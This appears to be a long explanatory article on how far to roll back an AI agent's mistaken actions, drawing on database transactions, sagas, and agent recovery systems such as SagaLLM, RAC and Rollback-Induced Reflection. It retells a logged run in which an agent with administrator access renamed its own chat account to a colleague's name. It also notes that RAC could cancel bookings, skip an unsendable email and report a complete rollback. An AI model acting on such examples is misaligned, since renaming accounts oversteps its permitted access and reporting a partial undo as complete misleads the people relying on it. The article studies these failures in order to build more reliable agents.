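# How much to undo when an AI agent's error spans several tasks

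## What it means to undo an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, querying databases, sending messages or spending money. Undoing an agent's work means correcting what some of those actions changed, either by returning to an earlier state or by taking new actions that make up for the old ones. The person or agent doing this has to choose a *unit of undo*, the set of actions they will reverse together or not at all. The unit could be a *step* (a single action), a *task* (all the actions that serve one request) or a *session* (one continuous run of the agent, which may include several tasks). It could also be the mistaken step and any later work that relied on it, regardless of which task or session that work belongs to.

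A model acts on files and mailboxes only through ordinary code. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, the code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model continues from it. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or something else stops it. Since every action passes through ordinary code, that code is the natural place to save a copy of a file or log a change before the change happens, but someone has to have set this up beforehand.

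### How one error reaches several tasks

Each step in a long run builds on the results of earlier ones, and an error can go unnoticed for most of the run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude mark where the error entered and where it surfaced in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error typically entered 18 percent of the way through and took another 67 percent of the run to surface. In 74 of the 95 runs, the system kept the wrong information and used it again. Human annotators have not yet checked Claude's annotations, but in 52 of the 88 runs, Claude placed the origin within one step of the mistake that people had earlier labelled as decisive.

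An error can spread to more places when agents work in teams. In those runs, one agent commonly formed a wrong belief and passed it to another in a message, and an agent then acted on it. Agents also pass information through *shared context*, meaning notes, memory or files that several tasks, sessions or agents read and write. If that memory outlasts the session, a wrong entry can resurface long after the conversation that produced it, which is why *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors as durable.

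### The agent's context and the world it has changed

An agent's *context* is the text its model works from: the instructions, the conversation and the tool results so far. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats the context as one half of the agent's state and the world the agent has changed as the other. The context is data, so one can always restore an earlier version by deleting everything added since, but the world can be restored only as far as the agent's actions can be reversed.

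Removing an error from an agent's context does not reverse the changes the agent made elsewhere. Wang, Wen and colleagues retell a logged run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Cutting back the context would remove the agent's mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, but its account would still have the wrong name.

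Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same error again. Even the figure of 35 may overstate how well the method works. Nearly all of the 95 runs were question answering or programming in sealed test environments, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. Agents that send mail and move money have more effects that restoring their own state would not undo.

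Restoring only the agent's context or only the world to an earlier state leaves the two inconsistent. If somebody restores the files but not the context, the agent may keep relying on a file that no longer exists; *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns of such stale claims. If somebody cuts back the context but leaves the world alone, the agent has no record of what it already did. *Planarian* (2026) therefore requires state management to cover both the local machine and remote services, and to keep them consistent with the context. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores context and environment together.

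Restoring both in full also erases what the agent learned from the failure. *Quine* (2026) argues for "rollback without amnesia", which means undoing the file edits but keeping the knowledge that the approach did not work. *AgentRewind* does something similar, carrying a memory of earlier attempts back to the restored point.

### Terms from database theory

Database engineers worked on much of this decades before language models existed, and their terms are still in use. A *transaction* is a group of operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. A bank transfer is the usual example, because a debit without the matching credit would make the accounts wrong. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, borrowed the idea from contract law, where either all the parties are bound or none are. A *commit* is the moment a change becomes permanent or visible to others. Until then, the system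 can abort the transaction, and none of its effects survive.

The only way to correct a committed transaction is to run more transactions. In Gray's example of an underpaid employee, the company leaves the original payment on record and makes another for the difference. Accountants followed the same rule with paper ledgers, adding a correcting entry rather than altering the original. An agent can likewise take a *compensating action*, which makes up for an earlier action that cannot be erased, as a refund does for a payment. A saga is a long job split into separately committed steps, each with its own compensating action. The design goes back to *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987).

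A *checkpoint* is a saved state to which the agent, its environment or both can return. A *rollback* is that return, made either by restoring a checkpoint or by reversing the recorded changes one by one. Restoring a checkpoint undoes every change made to its contents since it was saved, no matter who made it, while reversing recorded changes undoes only those changes. A *partial rollback* reverses some of the work and leaves the rest in place.

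Rollback cannot undo some actions. Gray called these "real" actions and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. The equivalent for an agent is an *external effect*, a change outside the state the system can restore, such as a sent email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, ranks rollback as the rarest capability among the systems it covers, with rollback of external effects rarer still.

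### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it would take to undo them:

- A **read-only** action, such as querying a database, changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- A **reversible** action has an exact inverse. The agent creates a file and can delete it again.
- A **compensable** action has no exact inverse, but a further action brings things to an acceptable state. The agent books a ticket and can cancel it for a fee.
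- An **irreversible** action has no remedy, or none at a bearable price. The agent deletes the only copy of some data, or a payment settles.

(Their own name for the read-only class is "idempotent", which is a little misleading. An idempotent action is one that has the same effect done twice as done once, and deleting a file fits that description while changing a good deal.)

Zhai and colleagues then show that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, somebody must pay for the compensation, and that after a conflicting irreversible action, nobody can fully satisfy the user. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because a better planner cannot lower the cost of an action already taken. The remedies are to change the tools or postpone irreversible steps.

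Their scheme assigns each tool a class before the work starts. This is difficult because the same call can change class over time. The purchase of a train ticket refundable until Friday is compensable on Thursday but irreversible on Saturday. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly classifies a trade inside its cancellation window as partially reversible and the movement of funds as irreversible.

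Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The person or agent restoring it must have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Overwriting a private file therefore counts as reversible if a copy exists and irreversible if not. A public post fails the last condition as soon as a stranger reads it, even if it is easy to delete.

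Whether something can be undone also depends on small technical details. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor was lost in all three. Classifying tools also takes judgement. Sufi reviewed the draft classes of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and the final classes matched the draft for only 75. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could repair it.

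A system whose undo button covers a mixture of these classes should at least make that clear to the user. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback dialog that previews which steps it will restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for.

### A wrong date, undone four ways

Suppose a conference organiser's agent handles three tasks in one session. In task 1, it saves a speaker's biography to a file and writes the date of her talk in the shared notes as 12 March instead of 21 March. In task 2, it reads the date from the notes, books a hall for the 12th with a 50-euro cancellation fee, and emails the date and place to 30 guests. In task 3, it corrects the caterer's phone number, which is in the same notes file. The organiser notices the wrong date after all three tasks are done.

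| Unit of undo | Still wrong afterwards | Good work lost |
|---|---|---|
| The step that wrote the date | The hall booking; 30 guests expect 12 March | None if only that line changes; the phone correction if the old file comes back |
| Task 1 | The hall booking; 30 guests expect 12 March | The biography, and perhaps the phone correction |
| The whole session, from a checkpoint of the files | The hall booking; 30 guests expect 12 March | The biography and the phone correction |
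| The error with all its dependent work | 50 euros gone; 30 guests have read a wrong date | None |

Undoing the step cleans only the notes and, depending on the method, can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four versions of a small text file, in which an agent made an edit and another writer later changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the later work all four times. A rule that restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit did nothing all four times, leaving both the later work and the mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's all four times. When both edits were on the same line instead, the merge changed nothing.

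Undoing task 1 adds a pointless loss, because the biography was fine. It gets no nearer to the hall or the guests.

Undoing the session is in some ways the worst choice. Restoring a checkpoint of the agent's files would erase the caterer's correct phone number but leave the hall booking and the emails in 30 inboxes untouched. If the restore also cuts back the agent's context, the agent will have no record of the booking. If it is then asked again to arrange the event, it may well book a second hall without cancelling the first. Adding compensating actions would deal with the booking and the emails, but the notes would still have the caterer's old number.

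The last row takes more work. The organiser or the agent removes the wrong date, cancels the hall, pays the 50 euros and writes to the guests, but leaves the biography and the phone number as they are. Undoing an error does not supply the right answer, so the agent still has to enter 21 March and book a hall for that day. Some effects of the error remain. As Wang, Wen and colleagues put it, "a sent message stays sent", and a guest may already have bought a train ticket for the 12th.

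### "Used the result of" and "happened later"

The last row depends on knowing what belongs in it. An error's *dependent work* is every action that used its result, directly or through other actions. Here, the agent read the written date in task 2, used it to make the booking, and then gave the booked hall's address in the emails. The phone correction used none of these results, so it is not dependent work.

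The phone correction happened after the error but did not use its result. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gave the standard definition of "happened before" for systems with several processes. Event *a* happened before event *b* if both took place in one process and *a* came first, if *a* was the sending of a message and *b* its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*. This order shows only that *a* could have affected *b*. Everything that used the error's result happened after the error, but so did plenty of work that never used it. Wang, Yu and colleagues note that "occurring later is not evidence of contamination", and so leave out links of mere sequence when they trace faulty memories through an agent's records.

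Restoring a checkpoint undoes everything that happened after it, at least in the state that the checkpoint covers. Liu, Ammann and Jajodia (2000), in *Rewriting histories*, objected that a complete database rollback undoes good transactions along with malicious ones. Lomet, Vagena and Barga (2006) wrote that the usual repair, reinstalling a backup and rolling it forward to a point in time, cancels many valid transactions, which people must then resubmit, often by hand. Their own system removed only the data that a flawed transaction and any transactions that depended on it had tainted.

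Undoing an agent's work is hard because it requires a *provenance record*, a log of which inputs each action, claim or memory came from. Gray mentions an early design by Davies and Bjork that stored the whole chain of dependencies, so that a correction could reach every transaction that had used the bad value. Most people were put off because they expected it to perform poorly, and Graham Wood later showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

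With agents, it is also unclear what counts as using a piece of information. To fix the phone number, the agent probably opened the whole notes file, including the wrong date. Software that logs reads by file would link task 3 to the error and undo the correction, while software that logs them by line would keep it. The model's context makes use even harder to determine, because the wrong date was in it during task 3 whether or not it made any difference. Wang, Yu and colleagues rely on the agent's software to record which sources each step cited, and they concede that gaps in the record let contaminated work through, while false links cause good work to be discarded.

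Even without a usable record, Lamport's relation puts an outer limit on the work an error could have affected. Another agent's work is safe to keep if that agent was working at the same time and had received no message and read no shared file that the error could have reached. Somebody has to check the rest of the work for effects of the error.

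## Sagas: undoing a long job one step at a time

Dependent work builds up when others can use a result before anyone knows whether it will be kept. A database prevents this for short jobs by hiding a transaction's changes until it commits. Sagas are meant for jobs that run too long to keep their changes hidden until the end. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, so other people and programs can act on the finished steps of a job that may later fail.

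### Inside one transaction

Database transactions guarantee atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, known together as ACID. Atomicity and isolation matter most for undoing work. Atomicity is the all-or-nothing rule that defines a transaction. Isolation means that transactions running at the same time produce a result they could also have reached by running one after another. Databases often achieve isolation by having each transaction lock the records it uses until it commits or aborts, so no other transaction can read a change that might still be undone.

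Undoing a whole transaction is wasteful if its hundredth operation fails and the first 99 were fine. To avoid this, a program can set a *savepoint* inside the transaction and return to it later, undoing only the operations since then.

*Nested transactions* go further by giving a transaction child transactions that can fail separately. *ACTA*, a formal language for describing transaction models (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992), expresses the rules as dependencies between parent and child. When a child commits, its parent and siblings can see its changes, but the changes are not yet permanent in the database. If the parent aborts, any child that has not committed must abort too. If a child fails, the parent can try something else and still commit. Some models, however, let the designer mark a child as vital, and the parent then cannot commit unless that child does. An agent's designer could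 use the same scheme to discard one failed subtask and keep the rest, as long as no outsider sees any of the work before the outermost transaction commits.

### Reading another transaction's unfinished work

Suppose an account holds 20 euros. Transaction A records a deposit of 100. Transaction B, which approves payments, reads the balance before A commits.

| Moment | Transaction A | Transaction B | Balance on record |
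|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 100 | | 120 |
| 2 | | Reads the balance | 120 |
| 3 | | Approves a payment of 90 | 120 |
| 4 | Aborts | | 20 |

B has approved a payment because of a deposit that has been undone. If B has not committed by moment 4, the database can abort it as well and run it again on the true balance. This is called a *cascading abort*. If a third transaction has read B's approval, it must abort too, and there is no limit to how far the aborts can spread.

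If B committed between moments 3 and 4, the database can no longer abort it, and the approval stays on record even though the money isn't there. Such a schedule is *unrecoverable*. A schedule is *recoverable* if each transaction commits only after every transaction whose changes it read has committed. The database could let B read the balance early, but it would have to delay B's commit until A had committed or aborted. That still allows cascades, so most databases let transactions read only committed data.

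The damage can be harder to spot when both transactions change the same number. In an example from *Transaction Recovery*, a set of lecture slides, one transaction adds 100 to x, and a second reads the new value and subtracts 100. The first then fails and rolls back, and the second writes its result. If x started at 500, it ends at 500, but it should be 400 because only the subtraction should have counted.

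An agent that acts on another agent's unfinished work is in B's position. Once it has paid a bill or sent an email, it has in effect committed, and aborting it will not recover the money or unsend the email.

### Garcia-Molina and Salem's design

Locks work well when transactions are short. A job that takes hours would lock its records for hours, and anyone else who needed them would have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem also pointed to deadlock, where two transactions each wait for a record that the other has locked. They cited an analysis by Gray in which the frequency of deadlock grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would cause 16 times as many deadlocks.

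They proposed splitting the job into steps T1 to Tn, each a short transaction that commits and releases its locks straight away. For every step except the last, a programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn−1. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, in which case the job is complete; or
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, for some j smaller than n.

In the second sequence, step j+1 failed. Its transaction aborted and left no changes to undo, so compensation starts with Cj. Compensation runs in reverse order because a later step may rely on an earlier one. The last step needs no compensating transaction, since nothing after it can fail, so a designer with one irreversible step should try to put it last.

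Running the compensations is called *backward recovery*, while carrying on from a recorded point is called *forward recovery*. If the system records a point after every step, it can retry whatever failed and never needs to compensate. Garcia-Molina and Salem thought this suited jobs that should always succeed in the end, such as calculating the interest on a bank's accounts.

Backward and forward recovery can also work together. Suppose the system recorded a restart point after T2 and crashes during T4. It aborts T4, runs C3 to get back to the restart point, and then runs T3 and T4 again. Returning to a savepoint inside a transaction only discards changes that other transactions haven't seen, but T3 had already committed, so undoing it requires a compensating transaction.

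The 1987 design had only two levels, the saga and its steps. *Modeling Long-Running Activities as Nested Sagas* (Garcia-Molina, Gawlick and colleagues, 1991) extended it to sagas within sagas. A conference trip, for example, might include an inner saga that reserves a hotel room, a meeting room and a dinner. If the dinner fails, the inner saga can cancel the two rooms while the outer one keeps the flight and tries another hotel.

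### A trip that fails at its third step

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. Suppose the flight costs 300 euros with a 40-euro cancellation fee, and the hotel allows free cancellation. Run as a saga, the trip goes like this:

1. T1 books the flight, and the agent's software saves the airline's reference number.
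2. T2 books the hotel, and the software saves that reference too.
3. T3 asks for a car. None is available, so T3 changes nothing.
4. C2 cancels the hotel, using the saved reference.
5. C1 cancels the flight, and the airline refunds 260 euros.

The traveller now has no trip and has lost 40 euros. Forward recovery would have meant trying another rental firm, which most people would want first. Some would happily take a taxi rather than cancel the trip, so for them the car does not belong in the same unit of undo as the flight and the hotel. Whoever defines the saga has to know what the traveller wants, because the saga design can't determine that.

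The example also assumes that T3 had no effect when it failed. A database can guarantee this, but a car-hire website usually can't. If the connection drops just after the firm accepts the booking, the agent gets an error message even though the car is booked. Retrying could then book a second car, while going straight to C2 would leave the first one booked. The software needs to check with the firm whether the booking went through before doing either.

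A saga starts compensating only when a step fails. The conference organiser's agent wrote down the wrong date for a talk, but it booked the hall and emailed the guests successfully. No step failed, so a saga would have run to the end. Reversing a job after it is complete requires a saved log and a compensating action for every step, including the last.

### What outsiders did in the meantime

Between T2 and C2, the hotel has a booking and can act on it. Helland (2004), in *Why I hate the phrase “Long Running Transactions”…*, imagines that his reservation pushes a London hotel over an occupancy threshold, so the hotel brings in more staff and orders more food from the greengrocer. Helland wonders where such a "transaction" would end, and prefers to keep the word for work that a single service finishes in about a second.

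If he cancels, the hotel will know, but nobody will tell the greengrocer. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted the same limitation in sagas, which do not notify or abort other transactions that saw a result before the saga compensated for it.

For the same reason, a compensating transaction cannot just restore the old value. Suppose T1 raises the number of reserved seats on a flight from 40 to 41, and other customers then reserve five more. C1 has to subtract one from 46. If it wrote 40, it would erase those five reservations, much as restoring an old file erased another writer's paragraph in Waghmare and Sufi's test.

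### When a compensating action is sound

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, worked out what a compensating transaction C has to do for an earlier transaction T when others have already used T's changes. They set three conditions:

- If nobody has used T's changes, C must remove them completely. Running T and then C straight away leaves every record as it was.
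- Other transactions may see the data as it was before C or as it is after C, but never halfway through.
- C must not spoil what the dependent transactions achieved, unless that relied on T. More exactly, if some condition Q was already true before T ran, and the dependent transactions also ensure it, then Q must still be true after C.

Once C has started, it must also finish, even if it has to be retried after a crash. Garcia-Molina and Salem had admitted that a bug in a compensating transaction could leave a saga stuck, and suggested either having backup code ready or calling in a person.

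Korth and colleagues judge the result by comparing it with a hypothetical history in which T never happened and only the dependent transactions ran. If the two final states match, the compensation is as good as a true undo. A match is guaranteed if the operations *commute*, meaning that each operation in C gives the same result whether it runs before or after each operation of the dependent work.

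Suppose a flight has 40 reserved seats. Transaction T reserves 2 more, another customer reserves 3, and the compensating transaction C cancels T's 2, leaving 43. The total would also be 43 if T had never run. The order of adding 3 and subtracting 2 doesn't affect the total, so C undoes T exactly.

Suppose the airline has a rule that raises the fare from 100 to 120 euros when more than 41 seats are reserved. T brings the total to 42, the rule raises the fare, and C brings the total back to 40. The fare is still 120, although it would have stayed at 100 without T. The rule and the cancellation do not commute, because the rule would not have raised the fare if the cancellation had come first. Helland's hotel has the same problem with its occupancy threshold.

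For such cases, Korth and colleagues allow a weaker standard, in which the final state need only be acceptably close to the hypothetical one. One version picks a condition that matters and requires it to hold in the real state if it holds in the hypothetical one. If the hotel only needs enough food for its guests, some surplus vegetables do no harm and the compensation passes. If the airline requires a fare of 100 euros whenever 41 or fewer seats are reserved, the compensation fails unless C also resets the fare.

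Somebody who knows the business has to choose that condition. When a customer returns a purchase, the shop has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, and whether to cancel the restocking order that the sale triggered. No general rule covers these decisions. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace, 2013) surveyed the theory and found many rival formalisms but no accepted standard.

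An agent's designer has less control than the designer of a database. The airline decides what its cancellation service does, and the agent's software can only call it, so the airline mostly determines whether the second and third conditions hold.

### SagaLLM: the model writes the compensation

A classical saga requires a programmer to know the steps in advance and write each compensating transaction by hand. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) give much of that work to a language model. After people settle the plan, such as a travel itinerary the user has approved, the model turns it into a workflow. For each step, the model specifies one agent to carry it out, another to compensate for it, and a log format. The system checks the workflow, including the compensations, and revises it until it passes.

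The main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000. It has five steps: the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. At each step, a separate validating agent checks the inputs, the booking agent makes the booking, and the validating agent checks the result. The system saves the step as committed and records how to compensate for it only after the second check. Compensating for the flight out means cancelling the seat, claiming the refund, returning the money to the trip's budget and rechecking the hotel and train bookings.

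At that point, the step is committed only in SagaLLM's own records. The airline already committed when it confirmed the seat, so if the validating agent rejects the result, the system has to cancel the booking and perhaps pay to do so. A check before the booking is therefore more useful than one after it.

It is not entirely clear how much SagaLLM undoes. In a preprint of the paper, Chang and Geng write that a failure at step Tj triggers every compensation from Cj−1 back to C1. But their system also keeps a graph of which operations depend on which, and the published version says the system uses this graph to find the smallest set of affected operations. If the Cologne hotel booking fails, the system would cancel the flight to Berlin under the first rule but could keep it under the second.

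Chang and Geng also promise more than a saga can deliver. They list isolation among the guarantees, along with a rollback that returns the system to its original state. But the airline can see a booking as soon as it exists, and cancelling it may cost the traveller a fee.

In March 2025, researchers tested SagaLLM and four language models on problems from REALM-Bench, a collection of planning tasks they had developed. In one problem, a family must get home to a Boston suburb for Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m., and then one traveller reports that his plane will land three hours late. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive, cut the side dishes from two hours to 90 minutes and moved dinner to 6:30. All of this violated the constraints in the problem statement, and some of the mistakes remained after several rounds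 of replanning in the same conversation.

This is a good argument for having something other than the planning model check a revised plan. It is much weaker evidence about compensation, because the task was to write a new schedule and no airline or hotel had to reverse anything.

### RAC: fixed code works from a log

Perera and colleagues let the agent choose its steps as it goes and leave recovery to separate code. Their system, RAC, wraps every tool the agent can call. The wrapper writes an entry in a log before each call and adds the result afterwards. When a call fails, RAC works through a fixed procedure:

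1. If the fault looks temporary, it waits and tries the same call again.
2. If that does not work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. If that fails too, it rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates for the completed actions in reverse.
4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent carries on from there.

If a compensation fails, RAC logs the error and tells the user. The report in step 4 keeps the agent's context consistent with what has actually happened. For example, if a hotel booking fails, the agent can read that RAC has already cancelled the flight, so it doesn't have to work out what to reverse.

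To reverse a call, RAC needs to identify the tool that undoes it and that tool's inputs. A developer can specify these when setting up the agent, for example by pairing "book flight" with "cancel flight". The tool's maker can instead put the pair in the tool's description under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to agents. If neither has supplied the pair, RAC queries a language model, so a model may determine what the reversal consists of, although the code always sets its order.

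Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent built in the LangGraph framework, the same agent with instructions and examples on recovering from failures, and SagaLLM. They ran most tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeated each problem three times. In most runs, they let the model choose RAC's compensating tools. SagaLLM's published code did not run for them, and its developers did not reply, so they repaired it themselves. Those repairs may partly explain SagaLLM's poor results.

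The first tests used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. An agent succeeds if it solves the customer's problem or hands it to a human without leaving a mess behind. RAC succeeded in 97, 100 and 99 percent of runs, SagaLLM in 97, 98 and 100 percent, and the plain agent in 82, 90 and 45 percent. In the telecom tests, though, SagaLLM almost always handed the problem over and completed only 2 percent of runs, while RAC completed 99 percent. In those tests, RAC took longer than SagaLLM and used more tokens (the units of text a model processes), about 176,000 compared with 100,000.

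On five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions listed the possible failures in advance, nearly every system succeeded, but token use and running time varied widely. On one problem, SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took almost 11 minutes, while RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds. The plain agent did about as well as RAC. These tests give little reason to add a recovery system when an agent can anticipate the likely failures.

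Perera and colleagues then wrote three problems with failures that the problem description did not mention. In the first, machines break down briefly while the agent is scheduling jobs on them. In the second, they break down for good, so the agent has to give up cleanly. In the third, called the "Grand Rollback", the agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two. They also ran these problems with GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model. The table gives the successes out of three runs, first with Gemini and then with GPT-5.4.

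| Problem | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief breakdown | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| Grand Rollback | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

RAC did best overall, but only one of the three problems, the Grand Rollback, requires undoing several completed steps, and RAC solved it twice with Gemini and never with GPT-5.4. Even with Gemini, it recorded 15 compensating actions on this problem, where two cancellations should have been enough. Perera and colleagues attribute the worse results with GPT-5.4 to hallucination and say that firm conclusions would require more runs.

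SagaLLM's trouble with unexpected events came from replanning. When Perera and colleagues removed its limits in the permanent breakdown case, it went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, and gave up after five million tokens. If each compensation had been a real cancellation, the recovery attempt would have done far more harm than the original fault.

The size of RAC's advantage is uncertain. Perera and colleagues put it at 1.5 to 8 times in speed and token use, while the abstract on the conference website gives "10X or more". Some of their individual results are well above both figures and others well below. They also report RAC's success on one REALM-Bench problem as three out of three in one place and one out of three in another, apparently for the same model.

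### Who should decide the compensation

The case for fixed code is strongest for recording what happened and reversing it in order. A log keeps a confirmation number that a model could lose halfway through a long conversation, and a model adds little by improvising the sequence. The plain agents never completed the Grand Rollback with either model, even with instructions and examples.

It is harder to say who should choose the compensating action. Perera and colleagues also ran seven of the REALM-Bench problems with handwritten pairs, and RAC succeeded every time, as it did in the main results with pairs chosen by the model. But every tool in these tests had a suitable tool for reversing it, so the choice was probably easy. A model may do worse when the right reversing tool is less obvious, as Sufi's many corrections to an AI's draft ratings suggest.

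A wrong choice matters more because RAC assumes that a call had no side effects if it finds no compensating tool for it. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which can't be undone. Stopping with an error each time would make the system unusable. But most emails can't be unsent either, so RAC could cancel two bookings, skip the email that announced them, and report a complete rollback. In Zhai and colleagues' terms, it would be treating an irreversible action as read-only. Developers could avoid this by labelling every tool that has no compensating action as either harmless or impossible to undo. Perera and colleagues suggest letting the user or a model decide, but leave that to future work.

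The maker of a tool is usually in the best position to pair each action with the compensation that undoes it. The airline knows whether its cancellation service also releases the seat and resets the fare, while an agent can only guess from the service's name. A model could draft the pair, and a person could check it once, before anything has gone wrong. Other compensations need a model after the error has happened. An apology to 30 guests who received the wrong date has to fit what the earlier email said, so a model might write it while fixed code makes sure it is sent.

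When RAC rolls back, it reverses everything in the log. Perera and colleagues reason that a partial rollback would be unlikely to help, because RAC has already tried repeating the call and using another tool. In the Grand Rollback, they describe the three people's flights as unrelated, yet the agent passes only if it cancels the two good bookings. That is right for a group that will travel together or not at all, but for three colleagues going to different cities, it would ruin two trips because of a problem with the third. Since RAC keeps one log per agent, a failure in an afternoon task could also cancel bookings from the morning, unless somebody starts a new log for each task.

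## Rewinding inside one task: how far back to go

An agent that goes wrong partway through a task can carry on and try to repair the damage, or return to a checkpoint and redo the work from there. Repair often fails. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated customer service, scripted tool use and personal apps, and had other language models take over just after each one. The best of 12 models fully recovered in 16 percent of its runs without help, and in 27 percent with guidance on how to repair the error. The models' limitations don't fully explain these low rates, because the researchers could demonstrate a fix for only 57 of the 129 mistakes.

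Going back avoids some of this repair work, but somebody has to choose the checkpoint. The cause of the failure is still there if the checkpoint is too recent, and the agent loses good work if it is too early.

### Three decisions in Rollback-Induced Reflection

In September 2026, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* introduced Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), a system that splits the problem into three decisions: when to consider going back, which checkpoint to restore, and what knowledge to keep. RIR saves the environment and the agent's context before every action. The language model that runs the agent also makes these decisions, in separate calls with their own instructions.

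A review starts when the agent asks for one or when one falls due. The reviewing model reads the history and decides whether the agent should continue or go back. If the agent continues, the reviewer gives an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps L until the next review:

L = 4 + (1 − ρ)(8 − 4)

The next review comes after four steps if the urgency is 1 and after eight if it is 0. The agent can request a rollback but can't order one. The reviewer first has to consider whether an action failed for a reason the agent can fix without going back, such as being in the wrong room. It should approve a rollback if the agent keeps repeating itself without making progress or if an earlier decision has made the goal unreachable.

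The reviewer also writes a diagnosis of the failure. A second call uses the diagnosis to find a short stretch of the history that probably contains the cause, and a third compares the checkpoints in that stretch. The rule is to restore the latest checkpoint that removes the cause, because an earlier one would discard more work for no benefit. The model applies this rule by reading short summaries of each state, so its choice can only be as accurate as the diagnosis.

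RIR stores what survives a rollback in a memory outside the checkpoints. This memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts, and an analysis of why the latest attempt failed. Facts and milestones accumulate, but each failure analysis replaces the previous one. The memory leaves out the agent's current state, because the rollback has just changed it. For example, it can record that there is a cloth in cabinet 1, but not that the agent is holding the cloth.

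In one run, an agent in a simulated house had to put a soap bottle on the toilet. It searched three cabinets, took a spray bottle from the third, and put that on the toilet instead. RIR returned it to the moment before it opened the third cabinet. The agent still had the information about what was in the cabinets, so it went on to the countertop and found the soap bottle. By its own rule, RIR should have gone back one step less, to just before the agent took the spray bottle, but the extra step only made the agent repeat one action.

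### The recovery operator

The paper describes any such recovery as one operation with two settings:

R(k, M⁺): (sₜ, hₜ, M) → (sₜ₋ₖ, hₜ₋ₖ, M⁺)

Here t is the current step, s is the state of the environment, h is the agent's context, M is the memory, and M⁺ is the updated memory. The rollback depth k is the number of steps to go back. With k = 0, only the memory changes, which amounts to giving the agent advice. With k = t, the agent starts over.

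The paper proves that the best policy that can rewind to any depth succeeds at least as often as the best policy restricted to certain depths, because the free policy can always copy the restricted one. The proof doesn't show that a language model will choose the depth well, and the paper calls the result a statement of capacity, not a guarantee of performance.

### Going back can make things worse

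The researchers tested RIR on household tasks (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and questions that require web searches and files (GAIA). They compared it with five other methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting and has no built-in way to recover from errors. Self-Refine and Reflexion give the agent written feedback, and Reflexion also restarts the task once. LATS explores several branches. GA-Rollback checks the work at intervals and goes back when it finds an unreliable step. The table shows average success rates across the three benchmarks, in percent.

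| Model | ReAct | GA-Rollback | Best of the five | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 41.0 | 43.9 (Reflexion) | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 62.9 (ReAct) | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 | 70.0 | 73.5 (Reflexion) | 76.5 |

RIR came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion led by two points. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback did much worse than no recovery. On ScienceWorld it rewound about three times per task, compared with about once for RIR.

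The researchers also tested RIR on ScienceWorld with parts removed or replaced. With Qwen3.8-27B, the full system succeeded on 79.7 percent of tasks, compared with 75.6 percent when it kept the written lessons but never went back. Going back to a badly chosen checkpoint was worse than not going back, with success rates of 71.6 percent when the system always returned to the start and 72.0 percent when it picked a checkpoint in a single pass.

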